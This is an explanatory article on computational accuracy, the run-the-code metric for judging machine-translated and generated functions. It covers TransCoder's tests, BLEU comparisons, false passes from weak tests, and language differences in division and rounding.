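# Computational accuracy: judging generated code by running it, and what languages, compilers and computing resources do to the result

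## What computational accuracy measures and why it was introduced

Computational accuracy (CA) is the share of functions written by a machine-learning model that return the same output as a trusted function on every input in a test set. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure to evaluate TransCoder, a Facebook AI model that translates code between C++, Java and Python. Most earlier researchers in code translation had scored a translation by how closely its text resembled a human-written version.

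### Functions, compilers and tests

A function is a named piece of a program that takes some values, its arguments, and usually returns a result. A function that averages two numbers takes 3 and 5 and returns 4. Programmers write functions as text, which a processor cannot execute, so another program has to translate or run it. For C++ that program is a compiler, which converts the text into machine instructions before anything runs. If the text breaks the rules of the language, for example by using a variable with no declared type, the compiler stops with an error and there is nothing to run. Java also has a compiler. Python code usually goes through an interpreter instead, which executes the program without a separate build step, so many mistakes appear only when the program runs. In TransCoder's results, 27.2% of translations from C++ to Java did not compile, while the figure for translations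 into Python is zero because Lachaux and colleagues counted even Python syntax errors as run-time failures.

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one function with chosen arguments and checks the result. For example, a test might call an averaging function with 3 and 5 and check that it returns 4.

The models are neural networks trained on large collections of source code. They produce code one token at a time. A token is a small unit of program text, such as a name, a number, a bracket or an operator. In code generation, the model writes code from a description in ordinary language. In code translation, it is given a function in one programming language and must write one in another language that does the same job. Translation is useful to organisations with old software. Lachaux and colleagues cite the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which spent around $750 million and five years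 moving its platform from COBOL, a language from the 1950s, to Java.

The Facebook team trained TransCoder on code from the hosting site GitHub, without matched pairs of functions in different languages, but needed matched functions to test it. They assembled 852 parallel functions for validation and testing from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes solutions to programming problems in several languages. Each translation, or candidate, could therefore be compared with a human-written counterpart in the target language, the reference function.

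### Comparing the text

The simplest comparison is reference match, the percentage of candidates identical to the reference, token for token. It almost never counts a wrong candidate as correct. But programmers can write the same function in many ways, and reference match counts all but one of them as failures.

BLEU is more lenient. Kishore Papineni and colleagues devised it in 2002 for translation between human languages, and it measures how many short runs of tokens the candidate and the reference have in common. Let *p*ₙ be the share of the candidate's runs of *n* consecutive tokens that also occur in the reference. The usual version combines runs of one to four tokens:

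$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right)$$

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference and shrinks when the candidate is shorter, so a model cannot raise its score by writing only the few tokens it predicts with high confidence. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

One of TransCoder's mistakes is a good test case for both measures. The model had to translate a small C++ function that averages two integers. Candidate 1 below is the model's translation, and candidate 2 is an invented alternative that differs from the reference only in its variable names.

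```
C++ source        int compute_average(int a, int b) { return (a + b) / 2; }
Python reference  def compute_average(a, b): return (a + b) // 2
Candidate 1       def compute_average(a, b): return (a + b) / 2
Candidate 2       def compute_average(x, y): return (x + y) // 2
```

C++ drops the fraction when it divides one integer by another, so the source function returns 3 for inputs 3 and 4. Python has two division operators, which Zadka and van Rossum (2001) proposed in *PEP 238*, a design document for the language. The "/" operator gives the mathematical quotient, and "//" rounds that quotient down. Candidate 1 kept the "/" from the C++ code, so it returns 3.5.

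Reference match is zero for both candidates, but BLEU scores the broken function about three times as high as the working one. Candidate 1, the broken function, differs from the 16-token reference in one token. It shares 15 of 16 single tokens, 13 of 15 pairs, 12 of 14 triples and 11 of 13 runs of four, for a BLEU score of 87.6. Candidate 2 renames two variables, which has no effect on what the function does, but it shares only 12 of 16 tokens, 7 of 15 pairs, 4 of 14 triples and one run of four, for a score of 29.6. The example is extreme because the function is so short, but the BLEU formula does not distinguish tokens that change the result from tokens that don't.

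### Comparing the outputs

CA ignores the text and compares behaviour. For each of *N* candidates, the evaluator runs the candidate and its reference on the same inputs and records a verdict of 1 or 0:

$$\mathrm{CA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} v_k, \qquad v_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_k(x) = r_k(x) \text{ for every input } x \in X_k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *c*ₖ is the *k*-th candidate, *r*ₖ is its reference function and *X*ₖ is their set of test inputs. A candidate that matches the reference on nine inputs out of ten gets zero, the same as one that does not compile.

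Suppose the test for the averaging function has two inputs, (3, 4) and (3, 5). The reference returns 3 and 4. Candidate 1 returns 3.5 and 4.0. Python treats 4.0 and 4 as equal, so Candidate 1 matches the reference on the second input, but it fails on the first and scores 0. Candidate 2 matches on both inputs and scores 1. CA for this pair of candidates is 1/2, or 50%.

The example also shows how much the verdict depends on the inputs, since candidate 1 would have passed if every pair of numbers in the test had an even sum. *Enhancing Large Language Models in Long Code Translation* (Li, Du and Li, 2025) gives essentially the same formula, but adds that CA measures whether two programs mean the same thing only if the tests cover all boundary conditions, the unusual inputs at which a function's behaviour changes. That condition is hard to meet, and without it a verdict of 1 means only that nobody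 has found a difference yet, though a 0 can still prove that the two functions differ.

The word "reference" has a subtler ambiguity. Lachaux and colleagues compare a Python candidate with the human-written Python function, while Li and colleagues define CA by agreement with the source program that the model had to translate. The choice usually makes no difference, but it does for the inputs −3 and −4. The C++ function drops the fraction from −3.5 and returns −3, while Python's "//" rounds down and gives −4. Candidate 2 is therefore correct by the 2020 definition but wrong if the C++ original is the standard. The same is true of the version with "//" that the TransCoder team presents as the correct translation.

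### TransCoder's results under all three measures

The case for CA in 2020 rested on a comparison of the three scores on the same model. TransCoder produced one translation per function, in each of the six possible directions (all figures except BLEU are percentages):

| Direction | Reference match | BLEU | CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 3.1 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| C++ to Python | 6.7 | 70.1 | 44.5 |
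| Java to C++ | 24.7 | 97.0 | 80.9 |
| Java to Python | 3.7 | 68.1 | 35.0 |
| Python to C++ | 4.9 | 65.4 | 32.2 |
| Python to Java | 0.8 | 64.6 | 24.7 |

Reference match greatly understated how well TransCoder worked. Only 3.1% of its translations from C++ to Java were identical to the reference, but 60.9% returned the right outputs.

Ranking the six translation directions by average BLEU gives the same order as ranking them by CA, and the correlation coefficient is about 0.98. These averages therefore don't support the conclusion of Lachaux and colleagues that BLEU "does not correlate well with the computational accuracy". They do show that a BLEU score doesn't reveal what share of translations work. Java to C++ scored a nearly perfect 97.0, but about one translation in five failed. Python to Java scored 64.6, and three in four failed. Lachaux and colleagues also described BLEU as relatively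 flat, which is true of the three lowest directions, where the scores lie within 3.5 points of each other while CA ranges from 24.7% to 35.0%.

The high correlation is weaker evidence for BLEU than it seems, because similarity between languages could produce it alone. Java and C++ have similar syntax, so translations between them tend both to share more tokens with the reference and to be easier to get right. In practice, researchers want to know which of two systems is better, or whether a particular candidate works, and they can't learn either from six averages over different language pairs.

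In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 translation systems on the same test sets and scored them with CA and with CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also accounts for program structure. On a test set covering five languages, UniTrans, which has a large language model repair its translations using test results, reached 94.36% CA. VIM-PT, a smaller network trained specifically for translation, reached 34.30%, although the two systems' similarity scores were close. Across the study, outputs that passed the tests had higher similarity scores on average than those that failed, but for systems built on large language models the gap was only about 10 to 13 points. Text overlap therefore gives some information about correctness, but not enough to replace running the code.

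CA drew some doubt from the start. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020), one reviewer credited the paper with showing that BLEU is the wrong measure for code translation. Another wrote that passing unit tests is "not a great metric either", though much better than reference match. This second view seems a fair summary of what the 2020 comparison established.

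The scores in the table above no longer reflect what models can do. Fan and colleagues tested newer models on a cleaned-up descendant of TransCoder's test set, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model with no special training for translation, averaged 89.79% CA over the six directions. It scored 88.38% from Python to Java, compared with TransCoder's 24.7%. The two test sets are not identical, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Facebook AI's *Deep learning to translate between programming languages* (2020), the public announcement of TransCoder, gives a higher figure for that model, with more than 90% of Java functions translated correctly into C++, but it counts a function as solved if any one of 25 candidates passes.

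### How researchers use the term now

CA is still the usual name for this measure in code translation. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the primary metric for eight models and twelve language pairs, and describes it as widely used. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same 0-or-1 formula to Rust, which TransCoder did not handle. But *Boosting Automatic Java-to-Cangjie Translation with Multi-Stage LLM Training and Error Repair* (2026) calls its equivalent measure "Functional Equivalence". It runs the source and the translation on the same inputs and rejects the translation if any test fails to execute or gives a different output.

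Researchers who study code generation from descriptions mostly talk about passing unit tests rather than CA. A typical benchmark is HumanEval, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes as 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a hidden set of tests that a solution must pass in full to count as correct. The standard score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This approach is close to CA, since both count a candidate as correct if every output is right. The difference is that a description, unlike a source program, cannot be run to find the expected outputs, so the tests have to contain them. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a synthesis of empirical studies, found functional correctness to be the most established measure of quality for such code. Text similarity is now a secondary measure. In *Contextualized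 Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026), for example, passing the tests is the primary measure and CodeBLEU a complementary one.

Researchers thus largely agree that generated code should be judged by running it, but a practical objection remains. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) wrote in *CodeBLEU*, the paper that introduced the rival metric, that CA is "weak in universality and practicability" because someone has to design it anew for each programming language, for specific compilers and for the computing resources available.

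## Choosing the test inputs, and how wrong code gets through

Computing CA for a new set of functions starts with choosing the test inputs. Lachaux and colleagues took matching functions in three languages from GeeksforGeeks, but these came without arguments to call them with, so the team generated the arguments at random. The procedure is simple, but its main weakness is that a small set of inputs misses many mistakes, a problem that also affects much newer benchmarks.

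### How the TransCoder team generated inputs

A random input has to be of the right type, since a function that expects a list of integers will probably crash on a word. Java code declares the type of every parameter, while Python code usually doesn't, so the team read the types from the Java solution and assumed that the other versions took the same parameters in the same order. For each function they drew ten random inputs of those types and wrote them into a test script. They checked the script by running it with the reference function in the candidate's place. If the reference's outputs didn't match its own on all ten inputs within ten seconds, for instance because the guess about the types was wrong, they threw the script away. Between 697 and 715 of the 852 functions had a working test, depending on the language.

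Inputs of the right type can still be useless as tests. For example, a function that treats a string as a number might give the same answer for every string of letters. The team therefore alternated between three sets of characters for strings: letters and the space, the ten digits, and just 0 and 1. For arrays of integers, they alternated between elements from 0 to 100, elements from −100 to 100, and only 0 and 1.

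As a last step, someone on the team manually checked and changed any test in which the function returned the same output on all ten inputs. This matters for one function that reports whether a long number, written as a string, is divisible by 13. Only one number in 13 is, so the chance that ten random numbers include no multiple of 13 is (12/13)¹⁰, or about 45%. In that case the reference returns "false" ten times, and a candidate that always returns "false" passes. The person checking the test can prevent this by adding a multiple of 13.

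### The arithmetic of false passes

The same calculation works for other mistakes. Suppose a wrong candidate differs from the reference on a fraction *p* of the inputs that the generator can produce. The candidate gets past one random input with probability 1 − *p*, and past *n* independent ones with probability

$$P(\text{false pass}) = (1-p)^n$$

| Share of inputs that expose the mistake | Chance of passing 10 inputs | Chance of passing 100 inputs | Inputs needed to catch it 95% of the time |
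|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1 in 13 | 45% | 0.03% | 38 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |

The faulty averaging function from TransCoder, which returns 3.5 where the reference returns 3, is wrong whenever its two inputs have an odd sum. Half of all pairs of integers do, so a test with ten random pairs would miss the mistake only about once in a thousand tries. If a mistake affects a fraction *p* of inputs, a 95% chance of catching it takes roughly 3/*p* random inputs, so a mistake that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

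The fraction *p* depends on the generator as well as on the code. The corrected averaging function, which uses Python's "//", still differs from the C++ original when the sum is negative and odd. If the generator draws both numbers from −100 to 100, about a quarter of the pairs expose the difference. If it draws them from 0 to 100, none do, however many pairs it draws.

Mixing several ranges, as the TransCoder team did, guards against this but leaves fewer inputs from each range. Suppose a function that should return the largest element of an array starts from 0 and keeps any larger number it finds. It is wrong only when every element is negative. Two of the three TransCoder ranges contain no negative numbers, so only three or four of the ten arrays could expose the mistake. If the arrays have five elements, each of these has about a 3% chance of being all negative, so the mistake would get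 through about nine times out of ten. The manual check wouldn't help either, because the outputs would not all be the same.

### Searching for inputs that expose mistakes

A programmer testing the largest-element function by hand would probably try an all-negative array early on. Software can also look for such inputs. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (Rozière, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the follow-up to TransCoder, used EvoSuite, an open-source tool that writes tests for Java code. EvoSuite repeatedly alters and recombines test inputs and keeps the ones that score best on measures such as code coverage, the share of a function's lines or branches that the tests execute.

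Coverage is a weak measure on its own, because a test can execute every line of a function without checking the result. Rozière and colleagues therefore selected tests by their mutation score. A mutant is a copy of the function with one small deliberate mistake, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A set of tests "kills" the mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original:

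$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{number of mutants killed}}{\text{number of mutants}}$$

One of their examples is a function that returns a number unchanged if it lies between a minimum and a maximum, and otherwise returns the limit the number has crossed. The mutant changes "less than" to "greater than" in the check against the minimum, so it returns the minimum for any number above the minimum. EvoSuite produced a test with the number 742 and both limits set to 0. The original returns the maximum and the mutant returns the minimum, but both are 0, so the mutant survives. The number 5 with limits of 0 and 10 would kill it, since the original returns 5 and the mutant returns 0.

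EvoSuite ran on 333,542 Java functions, with a limit of 20 seconds for each. For 103,488 of them, it produced tests that scored above 90% and contained at least two checks. To build training data, the team used existing models to generate 20 translations of each of these functions and kept the first one that passed the tests. Training on the resulting pairs raised average CA on TransCoder's test set to 66.3%, from 53.7% for the best earlier models.

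It is less clear how much the 90% threshold contributed. In a simpler version of the system, average CA was 60.1% with the threshold and 58.7% without it. Most of the difference came from Python-to-Java translation, and two of the six directions did slightly better without the threshold, so this is only weak evidence for strict test selection.

Another way to strengthen a test is to add many more inputs. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, credit EvalPlus, a 2023 project, with showing that established code-generation benchmarks had insufficient tests. EvalPlus gave HumanEval about 80 times more tests and added tests to MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

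More recently, researchers have trained language models to find test inputs that expose wrong code. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a programming problem and two candidate solutions. The model could run code and study the results before writing a small program to generate a test input. The training reward was 1 if the candidates' outputs differed on that input, 0 if they matched, and −1 if the input broke the rules of the problem. The penalty matters because almost any two programs will behave differently on malformed input, whether or not they are correct.

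Ma and colleagues then used the generated inputs to choose one solution from 64 candidates. They ran all the candidates on the same inputs and favoured those whose outputs agreed with the largest group. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the benchmark's own tests led to better choices than 64 random inputs. When they allowed up to 512 inputs per problem, the chosen solution was correct 74.5% of the time with the trained generator, 70.2% with random inputs, and 62.8% when they picked a candidate without running anything. However, for one of the two models that wrote the solutions, random inputs did slightly better than the trained generator on the medium-difficulty problems of another benchmark, OJBench.

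The generator also exposed a wrong program that had passed all the tests in an existing benchmark. The problem was to remove neighbouring pairs of numbers from a list, scoring the difference between the two each time, and to find the highest possible total. On the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, the program returned 167, while another that had passed the same tests returned the correct answer, 159. The wrong program had ignored the rule that the two numbers must be neighbours when they are removed.

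Methods like this suit CA well because the reference function supplies the right answer for any new input. But the inputs can still be biased. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests written by language models concentrate on the kinds of mistakes that models make, and often miss human ones such as integer overflow, where a result is too large for its type. That may matter less when models also wrote the candidates, but a model that writes tests can overlook the same problems as the model that wrote the code.

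### How often wrong code passes in practice

A published false-pass rate can be either the share of wrong candidates that pass or the share of passing candidates that are wrong. The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ applies to the first. The second also depends on how often the model writes correct code. Suppose a test lets through 10% of wrong candidates. If a model gets 80 functions out of 100 right, 2 of the 82 passing candidates are wrong, or about 2%. If it gets only 20 right, the same test passes 28 candidates, of which 8 are wrong, or about 29%.

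Some of the most detailed recent measurements come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in 12 Python projects. A model writes a patch (a set of changes to the project's code) and succeeds if the patch passes the project's tests. Developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may not cover the ways a different fix could go wrong. A patch to a large project is much bigger than a single function, so the rates below do not carry over directly to CA, but wrong code can pass the tests in both cases.

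Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write additional tests, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. They ran the new tests on the developers' patch and the model-written patches, and two of the researchers examined each case where the results differed. They found insufficient tests for 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and for 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a version whose tasks human programmers had checked. Among passing patches, 170 of 599 (28%) were wrong on the affected Lite tasks and 92 of 584 (16%) on the affected Verified tasks. These percentages cover only the tasks with insufficient tests, so the rate over the whole benchmark would be lower.

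One of the gaps was in a task from seaborn, a charting library. A function that fits a curve to *x* and *y* values had to handle missing data. The original test had values missing from both *x* and *y*. One model's patch removed the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when a value was missing from *x* alone.

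*SWE-ABS*, which has the same first author, found a much larger problem. Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the 30 highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified. They first had GPT-5 write tests for lines of code that the patch affected but no test executed. Then they had it write mutants, which are plausible but wrong versions of the developers' patch, and generated a new test to catch each mutant that still passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

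Mutants contributed more than coverage. The new tests caught at least one wrong patch on 190 tasks before the coverage step, 198 after it, and 251 with the mutants as well. This fits the seaborn example, where the original test could have executed the faulty lines without revealing the fault. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches by hand, classing 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but not the unusual ones.

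The 19.8% figure needs some caution because it depends on whether the new tests are fair. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests initially checked details specific to the developers' patch, which a correct alternative would not need to share. The researchers corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%. The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. A measured false-pass rate therefore depends heavily on how thorough the added tests are, and a low rate may only mean that they were weak too.

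The estimates are lower for shorter programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* for a false-pass rate of 6.5% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The sample contained only 101 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also measured the rate for repaired programs, by submitting 216 repairs of LiveCodeBench programs to the programming site LeetCode, which has its own hidden tests. All 216 had passed the original tests but differed from the original solution. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. The researchers suggest the rate is low because a repair starts from a program that is already nearly correct. Consistent with this, the rejected repairs contained more unnecessary rewriting than the accepted ones. A translation has no nearly correct program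 in the target language to start from, so the 6.5% figure is probably a better guide for CA.

### When added tests reject correct code

Adding tests can reduce false passes and never increases them, but it can create false failures. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They needed reliable tests for training a model, and started from DeepMind Code Contests, a collection of contest problems with correct and incorrect solutions written by people. For each problem, a language model wrote up to ten input generators, and each generator produced 15 inputs. The researchers took the expected outputs from human solutions that agreed with one another, rather than from the model. These solutions play the same role as the reference function in CA.

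On a sample of 257 problems, the share of incorrect solutions that passed fell from an average of 8.27% to 2.11%, but the share of correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. On almost half the problems, the pass rate for correct solutions did not fall, but on 20 problems it fell by more than 50 percentage points.

Some solutions listed as correct failed the new tests because they were wrong. On one problem, the new tests rejected three such solutions, along with 26 wrong ones that had passed before, and a manual check confirmed the new verdicts. In other cases the new tests were at fault. Some inputs were so large that correct solutions ran out of time, and some broke rules in the problem statement, so solutions did not need to handle them. Other problems had several valid answers, and a comparison with one expected output would reject the rest.

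Chambon and colleagues dealt with this by removing bad tests and, if necessary, whole problems. They flagged a generated test for removal if more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong output. They dropped a problem if it still lost more than a quarter of its correct solutions, or if more than 5% of the incorrect ones still passed. The thresholds are judgement calls, and stricter ones are not always better because, as the researchers note, aggressive filtering can leave mostly easy problems whose original tests were already adequate.

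This kind of filtering requires many known correct solutions. A CA test usually has one reference function per language, so an evaluator can't tell whether 1% or 90% of correct translations would fail on a new input.

Translation makes testing harder because the right output may differ between languages. Rozière and colleagues describe a factorial function, which multiplies all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. A Java version with 64-bit integers returns a negative number for 21 because the result is too large to fit. Python integers have no such limit, so the translation most programmers would write returns the correct value. A test based on the Java output would reject that translation, although many programmers would prefer its answer.

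The researchers had kept the integers in their tests below about 46,000 in size to avoid overflow, but that was not enough. Their system learned to write Python translations that imitated Java's limited integers. Some of these failed TransCoder's own tests, because the two sets of tests relied on references that gave different results. After a fourth round of training, with more translation pairs than in any earlier round, average CA fell from 63.1% to 59.4%, which Rozière and colleagues attribute to translations of this kind.

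### What a finite set of inputs can establish

If two functions give different outputs on even one valid input, they are not equivalent, but matching outputs are weaker evidence that they are. At 95% confidence, passing tests on ten independent random inputs rules out only mistakes that affect more than about 26% of the inputs the generator can produce. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes 299 passes. Neither result covers inputs that the generator never produces.

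Testing can prove that two functions are equivalent when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all, provided each function always returns the same output for the same input. A function of three true-or-false values has only eight possible inputs, but a function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second.

Inspecting the code doesn't always settle the question either. The divisible-by-13 function takes the absolute value of a sum before checking whether 13 divides it. A mutant without that step always gives the same answer, because a number's sign doesn't affect whether 13 divides it. A person can see this quickly, but *Precise Debugging Benchmark* notes that recognising such equivalent mutants is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly for every program. Equivalent mutants also mean that even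 a perfect set of tests may have a mutation score below 100%.

Finally, whether two functions are equivalent depends on which inputs are considered. The Java and Python factorial functions agree on every whole number from 0 to 20 but differ at 21, so they are equivalent only if nobody calls them with a number above 20. According to Rozière and colleagues, the programmers who wrote the functions in TransCoder's test set often assumed a limited range of inputs that would not cause overflow. The random inputs sometimes fell outside that range.

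## Running both functions and comparing outputs

An evaluator runs the candidate and the reference on the same inputs and checks whether the outputs match. The TransCoder team generated a short test script to do this for each function in each language. A script works only if its reference is correct and its comparison accepts a correct answer in any form. Later audits of the test set found many incorrect references and many comparisons that rejected correct answers.

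### Inside a test script

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ExeCoder*, a paper about a language model trained for code translation, reproduce one of the C++ scripts. It tests a function that searches an array (a row of numbers) for a target and returns the target's position, or −1 if the target isn't there. Shortened and lightly rewritten, the script looks like this:

```
int f_gold(int numbers[], int length, int target) {
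    for (int pos = 0; pos < length; pos++)
        if (numbers[pos] == target) return pos;
    return -1;
}

//TOFILL

int main() {
    int matches = 0;
    // ten arrays, ten lengths and ten targets are written out here
    for (int k = 0; k < 10; k++)
        if (f_filled(&arrays[k].front(), lengths[k], targets[k]) ==
            f_gold(&arrays[k].front(), lengths[k], targets[k]))
            matches += 1;
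    cout << matches << " of 10 outputs match";
}
```

The function `f_gold` is the reference. The evaluator replaces the comment `//TOFILL` with the candidate function, named `f_filled`. The `main` function calls both functions on each of the ten inputs and prints the number of matching outputs. The candidate passes only if all ten match.

One of the ten inputs is the array −24, −78, −32, −48, 0, 4, −42, with length 4 and target 0. Because the length is 4, the function should search only the first four numbers, which don't include 0, so the reference returns −1. A candidate that searched the whole array would return 4, because C++ counts positions from 0, and would fail the test.

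Both functions receive the same array, which could hide a mistake in a candidate that changes it. Suppose a candidate sorts the array before searching. The position it returns is usually wrong for the original array. But if the candidate runs first, the reference also searches the sorted array and returns the same position, so the candidate passes. C++ doesn't specify which side of "==" it evaluates first, so either function may run first. Giving each function its own copy would remove the problem.

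The self-check described in the previous section puts a second copy of the reference in the candidate's place. It removes scripts that crash or take longer than ten seconds, and catches most functions whose output changes from one run to the next.

However, a wrong function also passes the self-check, because its outputs match themselves. For example, a Python function that is missing its return statement gives the empty value `None` on every input, so the outputs being compared are always equal. The self-check also can't reveal a comparison that is too strict for code written differently, or a script that accepts arguments only in the form the reference uses. Most of the faults that auditors later found were of these kinds.

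### When two outputs count as equal

The team chose how to compare each function's outputs based on the return type of its Java version. Integers and strings have to match exactly, while decimal numbers only have to be close. Comparing strings in Java requires the `equals` method, because `==` only checks whether two strings are the same object in memory.

Decimals need some tolerance because computers store most of them approximately, and the order of operations can change the last digit. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An exact comparison would reject a candidate that adds the same three numbers in a different order. Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explain-then-Translate*, one of the papers that audited the test set, give the formula that TransCoder's scripts use instead. If *r* is the reference's output and *c* is the candidate's,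 they count as equal when

$$\left|\,1-\frac{|r|+10^{-7}}{|c|+10^{-7}}\,\right| < 0.001$$

The two numbers can therefore differ by about 0.1%. The small constant prevents division by zero when the candidate returns 0. But the formula uses the absolute values of both outputs, so a candidate that returns −2.5 instead of 2.5 passes.

Other evaluators use different rules. Rabbi, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *BabelCoder*, a paper about a translation system that tests and repairs its own output, round numbers to three decimal places before comparing them. The choice can change the verdict in either direction:

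| Reference | Candidate | Exact match | TransCoder's formula | Three decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6000000000000001 | fail | pass | pass |
| 5000.0 | 5003.0 | fail | pass | fail |
| 2.5 | −2.5 | fail | pass | fail |
| 0.0004 | 0.0001 | fail | fail | pass |

Some functions return nothing and instead change their arguments, such as a sorting function that rearranges the array it receives. For these, TransCoder's scripts compare the arguments after both calls. The scripts don't check printed text, so the team removed functions that mainly print or write to a file. A function that prints and also returns a value could stay in, but a mistake in the printed text would not count against the candidate.

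A test that compares only return values can't check functions that return nothing. Rabbi and colleagues found 33 such functions among the 464 Python functions in a cleaned version of the TransCoder set. They added return statements by hand and note that two earlier translation systems tested on the same data had not addressed the problem.

### Where the right answer comes from

TransCoder's scripts take the right answer from a human-written function in the target language. This function and the generated one are in the same language and run on the same machine, which makes their outputs easy to compare, but someone has to find or write a matching function for every language.

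Davis (2020), in *The test set for the TransCoder system*, pointed out soon after the model's release that CA doesn't require matching functions. An evaluator could run the source program and its translation on the same inputs and compare the results. Davis suggested that the team may have wanted matching functions anyway to compare CA with BLEU, which can't be calculated without them.

*Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UniTrans, a system that uses the source program in this way to check and repair its translations. A language model suggests ten inputs for the source program. UniTrans runs the program on them, discards any that are invalid and records the outputs of the rest. It then rewrites these inputs and outputs in the target language and uses them to test the translation.

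A third option is to store the expected outputs with the test. This works well for whole programs that read and print text, because the printed text can be the same in every language. Testing single functions requires converting the stored values into the target language. In *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) had language models convert the EvalPlus tests for 164 problems from Python to Java. About 5–10% of the conversions contained errors, mostly because of mismatched types. Some converted tests had the wrong expected output, so correct translations failed them. When the prompt specified the types, the error rate fell below 1%.

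Stored outputs allow a more demanding self-check than TransCoder's, because the dataset's own solution has to reproduce answers recorded beforehand. For *BabelCoder*, Rabbi and colleagues ran this check on Avatar, a collection of contest problems in Java and Python. They removed the solutions that failed their own tests, which were 10 of the 250 in Java and 11 of the 250 in Python.

The three sources can disagree about the same translation. For the inputs −1 and −2, the averaging function returns −1 in C++ and −2 in Python with "//". The verdict on a Python candidate then depends on which answer the evaluator treats as correct:

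| Python candidate | Output | Judged by the Python reference | Judged by the C++ source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(a + b) // 2` | −2 | pass | fail |
| `int((a + b) / 2)` | −1 | fail | pass |
| `(a + b) / 2` | −1.5 | fail | fail |

When code is checked against stored outputs, the verdict depends on which program produced those outputs. A version of the TransCoder functions hosted on Hugging Face includes a function for a sequence that starts at 1, where each term is three times the previous one plus two. For input 33, the stored answer is 11,118,121,133,111,045, which is mathematically correct. But the Java function returns a 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so the result wraps around to 1,286,960,901. A Java translation with the same return type would match the Java function on every input, but it would match only two of the ten stored answers because the other eight are too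 large.

Yang and colleagues found disagreements of this kind when they had UniTrans repair its translations several times. Some candidates passed the evaluation's tests but failed the tests that UniTrans had built from the source program. UniTrans tried to repair them and made them worse, so CA fell slightly in a few cases. They attributed this to mistakes that the evaluation's tests had missed.

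For someone replacing working software, the source program is probably the best standard for a translation, since other code may rely on exactly how it treats negative numbers. It is less suitable at the limits of a language's number types, where matching it can mean reproducing an unintended overflow, as with the factorial function in the previous section.

### Division, remainders and rounding

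Integer division isn't the only operation that differs between languages. Rabbi and colleagues also list the remainder operator, written "%", and the rounding of numbers that end in .5. The results below follow from each language's rules:

| Operation | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 divided by 2, as integers | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| −7 % 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 % −3 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2.5 rounded | 3 | 3 | 2 |
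| −2.5 rounded | −3 | −2 | −2 |

The remainders differ because the division rules differ. All three languages define the remainder so that multiplying the quotient by the divisor and adding the remainder gives back the original number:

$$a = b \times q + r$$

When dividing −7 by 3, C++ and Java drop the fraction and get a quotient of −2, which leaves a remainder of −1. Python rounds down to −3, which leaves 2. So a remainder in Python has the same sign as the divisor, while in C++ and Java it has the same sign as the number being divided.

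Python, C++ and Java have different rules for rounding a number halfway between two integers. Python's `round` picks the even integer, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. The C++ `round` function picks the integer further from zero, so −2.5 becomes −3. Java's usual function, `Math.round`, rounds up, so −2.5 becomes −2, although Rabbi and colleagues describe Java as typically rounding away from zero like C++. The C++ and Java versions of a function can therefore agree on every positive number but differ on negative numbers such as −2.5.

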